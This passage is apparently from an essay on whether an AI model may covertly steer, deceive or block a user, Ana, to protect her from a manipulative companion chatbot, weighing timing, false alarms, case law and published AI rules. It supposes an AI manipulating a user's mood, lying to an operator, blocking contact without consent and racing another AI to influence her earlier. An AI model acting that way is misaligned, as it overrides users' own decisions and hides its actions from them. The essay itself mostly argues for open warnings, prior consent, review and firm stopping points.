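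If the evidence is strong, steering averts 0.8 × 0.7 × 100 = 56, which leaves a net benefit of 46 after subtracting its downside of 10. If the evidence is weak, steering would avert only 0.05 × 0.7 × 100 = 3.5, which is less than the downside, so the assistant leaves Ana alone. The evidence is strong one time in five, so the plan is worth 0.2 × 46 = 9.2.

Waiting is therefore better by 1.2, even though steering works less well in week 4. An assistant that waited and then steered Ana regardless of what it had learned would score only 0.2 × 0.7 × 100 − 10 = 4. The delay alone therefore loses 4 units, while the option to hold back when the evidence is weak gains 5.2.

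Acting in week 2 would be better than waiting if steering became much less effective by week 4. If *s* is its chance of success in week 4, waiting is worth 0.2 × (80*s* − 10), which is less than the 8 from acting in week 2 when *s* is below 0.625. At 0.6, for example, waiting is worth 7.6. The assistant would then have waited too long by week 4, even though steering would still work more often than not and the last window of opportunity would still be open. No study has yet measured how quickly people like Ana become harder to reach, so a real assistant would not know whether *s* was above or below 0.625.

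The quality of the evidence matters just as much. If two more weeks of messages could only move the chance of loss to 0.4 or 0.1, waiting would be worth 6 even with *s* at 0.7, and acting in week 2 would be better.

Suppose the assistant can give Ana an open warning instead. The warning does 1 unit of harm by causing worry and annoyance, and has a 0.45 chance of working in week 2 and a 0.35 chance in week 4. In week 2 it averts 0.2 × 0.45 × 100 = 9 units of expected harm, so it is worth 8, the same as steering. If the assistant waits until week 4, the warning is worth 0.8 × 0.35 × 100 − 1 = 27 if the evidence is strong and 0.05 × 0.35 × 100 − 1 = 0.75 if it is weak. Both values are positive, so the assistant would give the warning in either case, and the delayed warning is worth 0.2 × 27 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 6.

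Delay reduces the warning's value by 2 units and gains nothing, because the new evidence could not change what the assistant does. Information is useful to a decision-maker only if some possible result would change their choice. When a response takes little effort and is worth trying even if the threat is unlikely, there is no reason to wait.

The assistant can also do both, warning Ana in week 2 and steering her in week 4 if the evidence is strong. The table includes this plan, on the assumptions that the warning doesn't affect how well steering works later and that the assistant can't tell whether the warning has succeeded.

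| Plan | Harm inflicted | Harm averted | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steer in week 2 | 10 | 18 | 8 |
| Wait, and steer in week 4 if the evidence is strong | 2 | 11.2 | 9.2 |
| Warn in week 2 | 1 | 9 | 8 |
| Warn in week 4 | 1 | 7 | 6 |
| Warn in week 2, and steer in week 4 if the evidence is strong | 3 | 15.2 | 12.2 |

The middle columns show Lazar's pairs. Compared with waiting to steer, steering in week 2 inflicts 8 more units of harm and averts only 6.8 more, so it is unnecessary in his sense. It does worse against the combined plan, inflicting 7 more units to avert 2.8 more. This second comparison hardly depends on how fast steering loses its effect. Even if steering became useless by week 4, the assistant could skip it and the early warning alone would still be worth 8, so on these figures steering in week 2 is never better than warning first.

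The assumptions behind the last row could be wrong. A warning might alert the chatbot's operator, who could then move faster. And if Ana has heard the warning and rejected it, steering her overrides her decision, so 10 may be too low a figure for that harm.

### False alarms

The example began with a 0.2 chance that Ana would lose her pension. An assistant would have to get a figure like that from a detector, and one that seems accurate can still be wrong about most of the people it flags.

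Suppose 10,000 people use the assistant and operators are targeting 100 of them, or 1 per cent. The detector flags 90 per cent of the targets and wrongly flags 5 per cent of everyone else. It raises 90 true alarms and 0.05 × 9,900 = 495 false ones. Only about 15 per cent of the 585 users it flags are targets. The false alarms outnumber the true ones because 99 per cent of users are not targets.

A second test would make alarms much more reliable. If the assistant checked the 585 flagged users again with equally accurate and independent evidence, 81 true alarms and about 25 false ones would remain, so about 77 per cent of alarms would be right. The probabilities at the two stages are close to the 0.2 and 0.8 in the worked example, and they show how waiting can produce such a large change. But the second test has to be independent. Two more weeks of the same flattery would mostly repeat the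 first result, whereas an attempt to turn Ana against her sister would be new evidence. The second test would also miss nine more of the real targets.

False alarms affect the two responses differently. Suppose every target would lose 100 units if nobody intervened, and the assistant responds to all 585 alarms at the week 2 rates of success. Steering inflicts 5,850 units of harm and averts 8,100, a net gain of 2,250. Warnings inflict 585 and avert 4,050, a net gain of 3,465. Warnings now do better because most of the people who receive the response don't need it. (Frequent false warnings would also teach users to ignore the assistant, so a success rate of 0.45 might not last.)

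### How researchers score early detection

Computer scientists face the same trade-off when they build systems to detect grooming, in which an adult gains a child's trust online to abuse them. Vogt, Leser and Akbik (2021), in *Early Detection of Sexual Predators in Chats*, note that most earlier work identified grooming in finished conversations, for use in prosecutions. After each message in a chat, their system either raises an alarm or keeps watching. It never declares a chat safe while messages are still arriving. Otherwise a predator could get past it by starting with a long run of harmless messages, as Ana's operator could with a few weeks of small talk.

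The system classifies the latest 50 messages at a time. It raises an alarm when the number of suspicious results among the last ten exceeds a limit called "skepticism". A higher limit makes alarms more reliable, but it also delays them and causes the system to miss more cases.

To score a system, Vogt and colleagues first calculate its F1, a standard measure of accuracy. F1 combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of grooming chats that the system catches. They then subtract marks for delay. An alarm after message *l* receives the penalty

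penalty(*l*) = −1 + 2 / (1 + e^(−*p*(*l* − 1)))

which is 0 after the first message and approaches 1 as the chat goes on. The system's speed is 1 minus the median penalty over the grooming chats it catches, and its final score is F1 × speed. A system with an F1 of 0.89 and a speed of 0.91 scores 0.81, which was the best result in their tests.

The value of *p* sets how quickly the penalty grows. By convention, researchers choose it so that the penalty reaches 0.5 at the median length of a chat. That would have been 1,055 messages, which Vogt and colleagues thought far too late to protect a child. They chose 90 messages instead, by which time a typical predator in their data had sent about 20 grooming messages. They could not have derived this choice from data alone, because it depends on a judgement about how much grooming is tolerable before someone steps in.

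An, Ryu and colleagues (2025) report in *Revisiting Early Detection of Sexual Predators via Turn-level Optimization* that this kind of scoring gives a system credit for a lucky guess when it raises the alarm during innocent small talk and the chat later turns out to be grooming. When they retested one of the earlier systems, nearly half of its alarms came at messages unrelated to grooming, and another 29 per cent came while the two people were exchanging ordinary personal information.

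They therefore count an alarm as correct only if it comes at a message that is itself risky, such as one that introduces a sexual topic or tries to arrange a meeting. They train their own system with rewards based on the same principle. The earlier it raises an alarm, the more it gains if the message is risky and the more it loses if the message is harmless. It also gains a full point for staying silent through a normal chat and loses a full point for staying silent through a grooming chat. Their system is slower than the earlier one, with a speed of 0.57 against 0.69, but its overall score is higher, at 0.365 against 0.062.

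Their results also show the problem of false alarms in real data. The test set had 69 grooming chats and 11,733 normal ones, so about 0.6 per cent were grooming. The earlier system caught every grooming chat, but its precision was 0.047, or roughly one correct alarm in 21. When the researchers removed normal chats until there were ten for each grooming chat, the unchanged system's precision rose to 0.188. The new system's precision also depended on the mix, rising from 0.475 on the full set to 0.819 on the reduced one.

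Research on scams scores delay in other ways. In *PreScam*, Sun, Ma and colleagues (2026) turned reports from American consumers into 11,573 scam conversations, each ending with a stage in which the scammer tries to obtain money or information. They set every detector to a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, then counted how many turns before the final stage it gave its first alarm. This makes detectors easy to compare, because none can gain time by raising alarms too readily. But since the conversations all come from scam reports, a false positive seems to mean an alarm raised too early in a scam, not one raised about a real friend. Sun and colleagues also found that current models struggle to follow how the risk escalates from turn to turn.

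Some systems adjust their behaviour as a conversation develops. *The Anatomy of Scam Scenarios* (2026) describes one that gives no verdict while a customer-service conversation is benign, then gives one once telling evidence appears. *An Explainable Agentic System for Detection of Conversational Scams with Summary-Based Memory* (Adnan, Manjunath and Khare, 2026) describes a detector that reviews a conversation every five messages if it finds no threat, and every two if the threat is high. Closer monitoring is an easy response to a weak suspicion, though Ana might reasonably want a say in how closely an assistant reads her messages. The detector caught all 83 scams in a collection of romance frauds, but this doesn't show how often it would flag a genuine romance.

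That gap matters for Ana because her assistant's hard task is to tell a predatory companion from an affectionate one. Vogt and colleagues admit that their normal chats included no deep relationships, which could cause false alarms in practice. Their grooming chats came from adult volunteers posing as children, so they may not closely resemble real cases. None of these systems was built to detect a chatbot that spends weeks befriending an adult.

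The grooming scores also leave out what happens after an alarm. Vogt and colleagues recognise this, and think the right level of skepticism depends on the consequences of each kind of error in each application. In the worked example, at the week 2 rates of success, steering is justified only if the chance of loss is above 10/90, or about 11 per cent, while a warning is justified above 1/45, or about 2 per cent. An assistant with a single alarm level for every response would therefore either warn people too late or steer them too readily.

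### What the calculation leaves out

In the figures for false alarms, steering all 585 flagged users produced a net gain of 2,250 units, so if no warning were possible, the calculation would favour it. That result is uncomfortable because the assistant would be manipulating 495 people whom nobody was targeting in order to protect 81 others. If the possible loss were ten times as large, the calculation would favour steering anyone with a little over a 1 per cent chance of suffering it.

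Most people who believe in rights will reject this. The 495 have a claim not to be manipulated, and a larger total benefit to strangers does not by itself cancel that claim. Lazar leaves room for rights in the moral weights, and he stresses that bystanders have strong protection against being used to avert a threat. If we raised the weight against steering from 10 to 50 to reflect this, steering in week 2 would be worth −32. But we can't derive the higher weight from the calculation, so we would be basing it on a judgement about rights that we had already reached by other means.

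Comparing the expected harm of waiting with that of acting also treats the operator as a source of risk, regardless of what the operator has done. Suppose the harmful measure is lying to the operator rather than steering. Harm to a liable operator counts for less than harm to an innocent one, so the assistant needs to know whether the operator is liable before it can weigh the harms. On one view, no probability of future harm can settle this, because a person becomes liable through her own conduct, such as being at fault or responsible for an unjust threat.

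The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a driver whose car is about to kill someone, although driving was permissible given her evidence. The culpability account implies that she is not liable, because she is not at fault. Many philosophers find that too restrictive and would let the victim defend himself. But even their view concerns a driver who really is about to kill someone, not the small risk that every driver poses when she sets out.

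One objection to this view is that defenders always act on probabilities. The man with the raised knife may be an actor rehearsing a scene, and nobody thinks a defender needs to be certain. This is true, but the defender who sees the knife has evidence that this man is attacking him now. An assistant that relies on a 15 per cent rate among flattering chatbots has evidence mainly about other operators, and an honest operator could escape suspicion only by making its chatbot less friendly.

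An alarm raised at a risky message is more accurate and also better in this respect, because it rests on something the chatbot has done. In week 2, Ana's assistant has only flattery and confidences as evidence, and these are much like the ordinary exchanges that An and colleagues refuse to count. In week 4, it has the chatbot's attempt to separate Ana from her sister, and isolating the victim is one of the tactics that grooming researchers look for.

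The calculation can still rule out some actions. If waiting, or warning Ana first, would lead to less harm on balance, then steering her in week 2 or lying to the operator is unnecessary and therefore wrong, however guilty the operator may be. If acting early would lead to less harm, the assistant still needs grounds for thinking that the operator is liable, or Ana's permission if the harm will fall on her.

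## How the kind of response changes the timing requirement

In ordinary self-defence, the defender harms the attacker, as when Victim's grenade kills Attacker. Much of the argument about imminence concerns how early someone like Attacker becomes liable. Lying to the operator about Ana's savings also acts on the attacker, but manipulating Ana's mood until she tires of the chatbot acts on the person under attack. Ana has threatened nobody, so even perfect proof that the operator is attacking her would not show that the assistant may manipulate her.

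### Three justifications for acting on Ana

Covert counter-influence could be justified by Ana's consent, by the much greater harm it would prevent, or by paternalism, which means interfering with a person for her own good without her agreement. Each justification has its own rule about timing.

If Ana has agreed that the assistant may steer her in certain circumstances, the steering does not wrong her, much as a surgeon does not wrong a patient who has agreed to an operation. Her agreement also determines when the assistant may start. She could permit steering in week 2, before any loss is expected, or forbid it until somebody asks her for money. But her permission must still hold when the assistant acts.

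The greater-harm justification is the choice-of-evils defence that Schroeder wanted the Nebraska jury to consider. Colorado's version, which the state's Court of Appeals quotes in *People v. Brandyberry* (1990), covers only conduct necessary "as an emergency measure to avoid an imminent public or private injury", and avoiding that injury must clearly outweigh the harm done. This strictness makes sense because the person harmed may be as innocent as the workman on the trolley track.

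But the workman would die to save five other people, whereas Ana would suffer both the manipulation and the loss of the pension, so she should normally decide which is worse. A doctor may not operate on a patient who has refused surgery, even if the disease is worse than the scar. The greater-harm argument becomes paternalistic unless somebody else is in danger, for instance because the chatbot plans to reach Ana's friends through her.

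In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill describes a man about to cross a bridge that an official knows to be unsafe. If there is no time to warn him, the official may pull him back, because the man does not want to fall into the river. If there is only a risk that the bridge will give way, the official should just warn him, since the man may have good reasons to take the risk. Mill makes an exception for people who cannot think properly at the time, such as children and the delirious.

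Mill's timing rule therefore depends on whether there is time to warn the man that the bridge is unsafe. If there is, he can decide for himself whether to cross. Interference with someone who cannot think properly might begin earlier, but it has to end when that person recovers. To rely on this exception, Ana's assistant would have to show that Ana could not weigh a warning, and the fact that she rejected one would not be enough to show that.

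### Open warning

A truthful warning violates none of Ana's rights, so the assistant does not have to wait until a threat is imminent to give one. An honest operator is most at risk from a mistaken warning. If the assistant tells Ana in week 2 that her companion is trying to get her pension, and it isn't, the assistant has wrongly accused a company and spoiled something she enjoyed.

It can avoid this by telling Ana only what it knows: the operator makes money if she moves her pension, scammers often begin with flattery, and so far nobody has asked her for anything. Telling her this gives her something to watch for without accusing anyone.

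An open warning can still be manipulative. If the assistant exaggerates the danger to frighten Ana, it exploits her fear and needs the same justification as it would for steering her covertly.

### Reasons and evidence

A warning may take one message, but the assistant might want to argue its case over several weeks. It could put the chatbot's remarks about Ana's sister side by side, or compare the charges on the two pensions. The operator isn't entitled to have Ana stay uninformed. Other customers may have a right to privacy, so the assistant should not show her their conversations without permission.

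Ana may also want some peace. In *Peterson v. Sorlien* (1980), which concerned a young woman whose parents tried to remove her from a religious group, the Minnesota Supreme Court relied on an earlier ruling that courts must weigh a person's wish for peace against other people's freedom to speak to her. The assistant can respect both by dropping the subject when Ana asks, and raising it again only if something important changes, such as a request for money.

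The assistant can argue with Ana even if the danger isn't imminent. If anything, it has more reason to argue when the danger is remote. US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis made a similar point about political speech in *Whitney v. California* (1927), the case of Anita Whitney, whom California had convicted of helping to organise a communist party. He argued that a state may not suppress speech unless the evil it fears is serious and "so imminent that it may befall before there is opportunity for full discussion". If there is time to expose falsehoods by discussion, he wrote, "the remedy to be applied is more speech, not enforced silence".

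Brandeis nevertheless voted to uphold Whitney's conviction, because she had not argued at trial that there was no clear and present danger and because there was other evidence of a conspiracy to commit serious crimes. Teaching American History's *Whitney v. California* notes that the Supreme Court later overturned *Whitney* in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*.

Brandeis's rule binds governments, not assistants, but his reasoning is still useful because he judges imminence by whether there is time for the remedy to work. A danger six weeks away is not imminent if six weeks is long enough to answer it, and even a danger one day away may not be imminent if Ana will read the answer tonight.

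His confidence in discussion applies less clearly to Ana. He was writing about courageous, self-reliant citizens arguing in public, while she talks in private to one chatbot that is teaching her to distrust the people who would answer it. On his own test, this could make the danger imminent before week 8, because the opportunity for discussion might end in week 5. But discussion does not have to change Ana's mind, so it has still taken place if she reads the evidence and disagrees.

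### A requested delay before irreversible acts

The assistant could ask Ana to wait a week before making any transfer she cannot undo. If she agrees, the wait violates nobody's rights, since the operator has no right to an immediate sale. She could make the arrangement firmer by asking her pension company in week 2 to hold any large transfer for seven days, if it offers this service.

This request cannot harm Ana by coming too early, because the hold starts only when she orders a transfer. Until then, she keeps full control of her money. The hold may also remove the need for harsher measures. Brandeis thought that only an emergency could justify suppressing speech, and there is no emergency if Ana is still willing to listen and a seven-day hold gives her time to hear the other side.

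A delay that she has not agreed to is different, because it interferes with her property and could cost her money if prices move in the meantime. Once she orders the transfer, it is obviously about to happen, so the imminence condition does little to protect her and other limits have to. The hold should be short, she should know about it, and someone other than the assistant should examine the transfer during it.

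If Ana still wants to go ahead on the eighth day, the transfer should go through. A hold therefore will not protect her if the campaign has completely convinced her. That is a weakness, but a hold that lasted until she agreed with the assistant would take the decision away from her.

### Blocking contact

The assistant may block the chatbot at any time if Ana asks it to. If she hasn't asked, a block cuts her off from company she has chosen. An operator that is attacking her has little ground to complain about the block, but Ana could still object to it.

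American courts have considered a much more violent way of blocking contact. In the 1970s and 1980s, some parents who believed that a religious group had taken over an adult child's mind hired "deprogrammers", who seized the child, held him somewhere secluded and argued with him until he gave up the group. Some deprogrammers pleaded necessity in court.

William Eilers, aged 24, belonged to an authoritarian group called the Disciples of the Lord Jesus Christ. In August 1982, his relatives and the deprogrammers they had hired seized him outside a clinic in Minnesota while he was on crutches. They held him for five and a half days behind boarded-up windows, and handcuffed him to a bed for at least the first two. They claimed they had to stop him from killing himself.

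In *Eilers v. Coy* (1984), Judge MacLaughlin of the federal district court in Minnesota set three conditions for this defence. The captors must reasonably have believed that someone was in danger of imminent physical injury. They could hold Eilers only for as long as it took to get him to the proper authorities. They also had to use the least restrictive means of preventing the harm.

MacLaughlin doubted that any danger was imminent. The fear of suicide came from a two-month-old letter, and a psychiatric social worker who interviewed Eilers three weeks before the abduction had found that he was not dangerous. But even assuming the danger was imminent, MacLaughlin held that the defence failed because the captors could have gone to the police, begun proceedings to commit Eilers to hospital or found him professional psychiatric help, and had not even considered these options. He added that the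 defence of necessity "eventually dissipates", but declined to set a general time limit.

The Colorado case, Brandyberry, is closer to Ana's because the captors feared injury to the victim's mind. In 1987, deprogrammers seized a 29-year-old member of the Unification Church from a Denver street. They argued that the church was destroying her ability to think and act freely. A jury acquitted them, and the prosecution appealed against the trial judge's decision to let the jury hear this defence.

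The Colorado Court of Appeals agreed with the prosecution. The woman had belonged to the church for more than six years and appeared physically and mentally healthy. At best, the evidence suggested she might suffer emotional, psychological, sociological or economic harm in future, and a "generalized fear of future injury" was not enough. The captors also had not sought help from the police or the courts, for example by applying for guardianship. Judge Dubofsky wrote separately that the defence might succeed in extreme cases, such as a religion that practised human sacrifice or physically restrained its members.

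Blocking an app is far milder than kidnapping, and the judges were also concerned with religious freedom. Still, the Colorado court rejected the argument that slow influence is itself the emergency, and the assistant would be relying on that argument if it blocked the chatbot in week 4. By week 8, it could point to a specific and imminent loss. That might satisfy Colorado's first requirement, but not Minnesota's, because losing a pension is not a physical injury.

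Even in week 8, the assistant would have to explain why it had not contacted the pension company or a regulator. An assistant that can make phone calls and send emails will usually have some lawful alternative to blocking. Blocking without Ana's agreement is therefore justified only if the loss is serious as well as imminent, nothing milder is available, and the block ends as soon as somebody with proper authority can take over. An open block that Ana can lift whenever she likes is much easier to justify, because it only prompts her to pause.

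### Covert steering

Covert steering violates Ana's rights and hardly anyone else's. The operator may lose a sale, but it had no right to a sale won by manipulation. The operator's guilt therefore makes little difference to whether the assistant may covertly steer Ana.

To steer Ana without her consent, the assistant would have to show that the loss was too close to leave time to talk to her. But steering usually takes time too. The assistant can hardly make Ana tired of a companion in the ten minutes before she orders a transfer. In the early weeks, when steering might work, a warning or a hold would probably work too, so steering tends to be unnecessary.

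A quick deception would avoid this problem. In week 8, the assistant could falsely tell Ana that the pension company's website was down. Mill might approve of the lie if Ana were about to send her savings to the wrong account by mistake, since she would not want that. But Ana intends to make this transfer, and the assistant could ask the company for a real hold instead of lying.

In perhaps weeks 5 to 7, Ana might ignore every warning and refuse a hold, yet still be open to steering she didn't notice. If the assistant steered her then, it would be using manipulation to override an adult's stated decision about her own money. Some people will think it should do so anyway, because otherwise she will probably lose her pension. But this would be justified only if she were unable to make the decision, and an assistant whose advice she has just rejected is badly placed to judge that.

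### Standing consent

Ana can deal with that period in advance by giving the assistant standing consent in week 0, before she has met the chatbot. She might allow it to hide messages that ask for money, to hold any transfer above a tenth of her pension, or to steer conversations away from the chatbot without telling her. She could require two separate signs of a campaign before it acts, and set a date when the permission expires.

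People can consent to something that is kept secret from them. Those who join a drug trial, for example, agree that they may receive a placebo and that nobody will tell them which pill they are taking. Ana could likewise know what the assistant may do without knowing when it is doing it. A general instruction to keep her safe would not be enough, because she could not foresee what she was agreeing to. A consent box that the assistant's maker had ticked for her would not be enough either.

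Suppose that Ana withdraws her permission in week 6. A capable campaign would try to bring this about, since it is an easy way to disarm the assistant. But Ana might also have good reasons. After six weeks of the arrangement, she may have found that she hates not knowing which messages she is missing.

Ulysses faced a simpler version of this problem. He had his sailors tie him to the mast so he could hear the Sirens, and told them to tie him tighter if he begged for release. He knew what the song would do to him and roughly how long it would last. Ana's assistant does not know whether she is being influenced, and a request to stop looks the same either way.

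The Minnesota judges in Peterson v. Sorlien had to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes should count. In May 1976, Susan Peterson's father took her, then 21, to a house in Minneapolis to separate her from The Way Ministry. For about two days she lay curled up, crying and covering her ears. Then her mood changed, and she played softball in a park, flew to Ohio and spoke to an FBI agent without complaining. After sixteen days she went back to her fiancé and The Way, and sued for false imprisonment.

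The Minnesota Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict against her on that claim. It decided the case on consent and did not consider whether any harm had been imminent. Chief Justice Sheran thought the group's methods might have impaired her judgement at first, so that her consent became "a function of time". Her cooperation over the next thirteen days therefore determined how the court should treat the first three. He added that consent would count for less outside a parent-child relationship. He also declined to endorse self-help and wrote that the law requires the least restrictive alternative.

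Two justices dissented in part. Justice Wahl objected to letting later agreement excuse the father's earlier actions, and Justice Otis pointed out that a captive may give in from exhaustion. In Eilers, MacLaughlin gave no weight to Eilers's apparent agreement, because Eilers was under guard and said he had been pretending.

The dissenters' objection is even stronger for covert steering. If Ana's thanks in week 9 counted as consent, the assistant could produce that consent by manipulating her, and the more thoroughly it changed her mind, the better its excuse would be. She therefore has to give permission beforehand, while she is free to refuse and neither system is trying to influence her.

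That favours the Ana of week 0 over the Ana of week 6, but it does not give the earlier Ana unlimited authority. A reasonable compromise is to treat the two kinds of measure differently when she withdraws consent. Covert steering should stop at once, because continuing it would mean manipulating someone who has just refused. The hold on large transfers could continue for another seven days, if she agreed to that in week 0, because it only postpones what she wants to do. During those days she could review the record with someone she had named in advance. She should not have to rely on her sister alone, whom the chatbot has taught her to distrust.

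If she still refuses after seven days, the assistant should accept her decision. Reporting the operator to a regulator does not manipulate her, so the assistant may still do that if she permitted it or if it can do so without revealing her private messages.

### The developers' published rules

*Claude's Constitution*, the rules Anthropic publishes for its AI model Claude, would forbid most covert steering. The current version, released in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), says Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and accurate and relevant appeals to emotion, and should not exploit psychological weaknesses. It defines manipulation as influencing people through illegitimate means that "bypass their rational agency". Working on Ana's mood to separate her from the chatbot would almost certainly count.

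The honesty rules also protect the operator. Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive "anyone it's interacting with", so it could not give the operator a false figure for Ana's savings, though it could decline to give any figure. This standard is stricter than most theories of self-defence, which would let a defender lie to a liable attacker if the lie were necessary and proportionate. Anthropic does not quite make honesty an absolute rule, but it includes no exception for imminent danger.

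Ana might be able to give standing consent to specified deceptions in week 0. Anthropic defines deception as creating false beliefs that a person has not consented to and would not consent to if she understood what was happening, and Claude is allowed to lie to a user who asks it to. The definition of manipulation does not mention consent, so it is unclear whether she could authorise the assistant to exploit her weaknesses.

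OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the company's formal framework for how models should behave, including how they should respect user freedom. When OpenAI announced an earlier version in February 2025, it wrote that models should help users make their own best decisions and avoid "steering users with an agenda". An assistant that is secretly trying to save Ana's pension has an agenda, even if she would share it.

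The 2025 version also contained a rule headed "Try to prevent imminent real-world harm", according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. A duty to prevent imminent harm does not permit every means of preventing it. The assistant could follow both rules by warning Ana openly.

Models do not always follow such rules. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against published rules, using AI models to judge the answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored an average of 84 per cent on Anthropic's rules at the time. GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent but did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Newer models have replaced both, so the scores are out of date, but Ana would still be unwise to assume that a model will always follow a published rule.

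### Is the assistant running a campaign of its own?

An assistant that secretly steers Ana for weeks is running a slow influence campaign, even though it means well. Irving meant well too, but there was still something wrong with manipulating Tonya.

In some respects the assistant would be more dangerous than the chatbot. It sees all of Ana's messages, and she relies on it for other things. Its maker might sell pensions too. If the chatbot were honest, the assistant would be the only system manipulating her.

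The assistant could also find a reason to keep steering Ana whatever happened, because the steering would seem to be working if she grew cooler towards the chatbot, and she would seem to need more of it if she grew warmer. Each nudge would be tiny, and the assistant could defend it with the same argument the operator makes about each compliment.

Ana's consent is the best answer to this worry. If she approved the aim and the methods in week 0, the assistant is carrying out her plan. Without her consent, the worry seems correct, and the assistant can claim at most that its campaign is better than the operator's.

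### Two systems acting earlier and earlier

Suppose the chatbot's operator expects the assistant to start steering Ana in week 4. The chatbot then has a reason to make her distrust the assistant in week 3. If the assistant predicts this, it has a reason to start in week 2, and so on back to the first evening. Each system can describe its own move as a defence against the other. Ferzan raised the same problem about hostile countries that stockpile weapons.

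This can happen even if neither system intends harm. To an honest companion, an assistant that hides messages and worsens Ana's mood appears to be trying to isolate her from a friend. A companion designed to protect its users might respond by steering her back. Two well-meaning systems would then be secretly influencing her from the first week, with almost no evidence on either side.

The harm from a race to act first depends on what kind of action the systems move earlier. Giving a truthful warning in week 1 instead of week 4 does little harm, since the companion can answer it openly and Ana hears both sides sooner. A race to steer her covertly leaves her worse off with each step, because both systems act on weaker evidence and she cannot see what either is doing.

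A ban on unauthorised covert steering would therefore stop the worst version of the race on the assistant's side. A dishonest operator would ignore the ban, but the transfer hold helps against that operator. Nuclear strategists have long argued that a country whose weapons could survive a first strike has less need to strike first. Similarly, an assistant that can count on seven days to speak to Ana before any money moves has less reason to rush in week 2. The chatbot also gains less by moving early, since it must keep her convinced for a week while other people examine the transfer.

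### Disclosure, review and a stopping point

The legal scholar Richard Delgado took the idea of coercive persuasion seriously, and the Minnesota court cited him on it in Peterson. But he wanted strong safeguards for deprogramming an adult by force. In conclusions that MacLaughlin quotes in Eilers, Delgado wrote that a court would first have to find the person incompetent or under mind control. The person would have a lawyer and could call witnesses. Therapy could begin only after milder measures, such as time in a neutral environment, had failed, and the deprogrammers would have to report to the court periodically.

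Ana's assistant needs lighter versions of these safeguards, because it would do much less to her. She should know what it may do, and have agreed to it, before any covert steering. Afterwards, the assistant should show her everything it did, with dates and the evidence it had at the time. This disclosure comes too late to protect her from that steering, but it lets her refuse next time. Having to explain every step also makes the assistant less likely to do things it cannot defend.

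Someone else should review the record while the steering is still going on, and should be able to stop it. The reviewer could be a friend whom Ana chose in week 0 or an independent body. The assistant's maker should not be the only reviewer, because it has an interest in finding that its product acted well. In an emergency the assistant might have to open a hold before the reviewer replies, but steering that takes days to work leaves time to ask first.

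The assistant also needs a stopping point that it cannot move. MacLaughlin would not say how many days a justified confinement may last, which is sensible for a judge looking back at one case but less so for software deciding each evening whether to continue. Ana could set the limit at fourteen days. The number is arbitrary, like the self-torturer's stopping point, but without a fixed limit the assistant could always find a reason for one more evening. After fourteen days, it should tell her what it has done and go back to warnings, evidence and the hold on her transfers, even if the chatbot is still talking to her.
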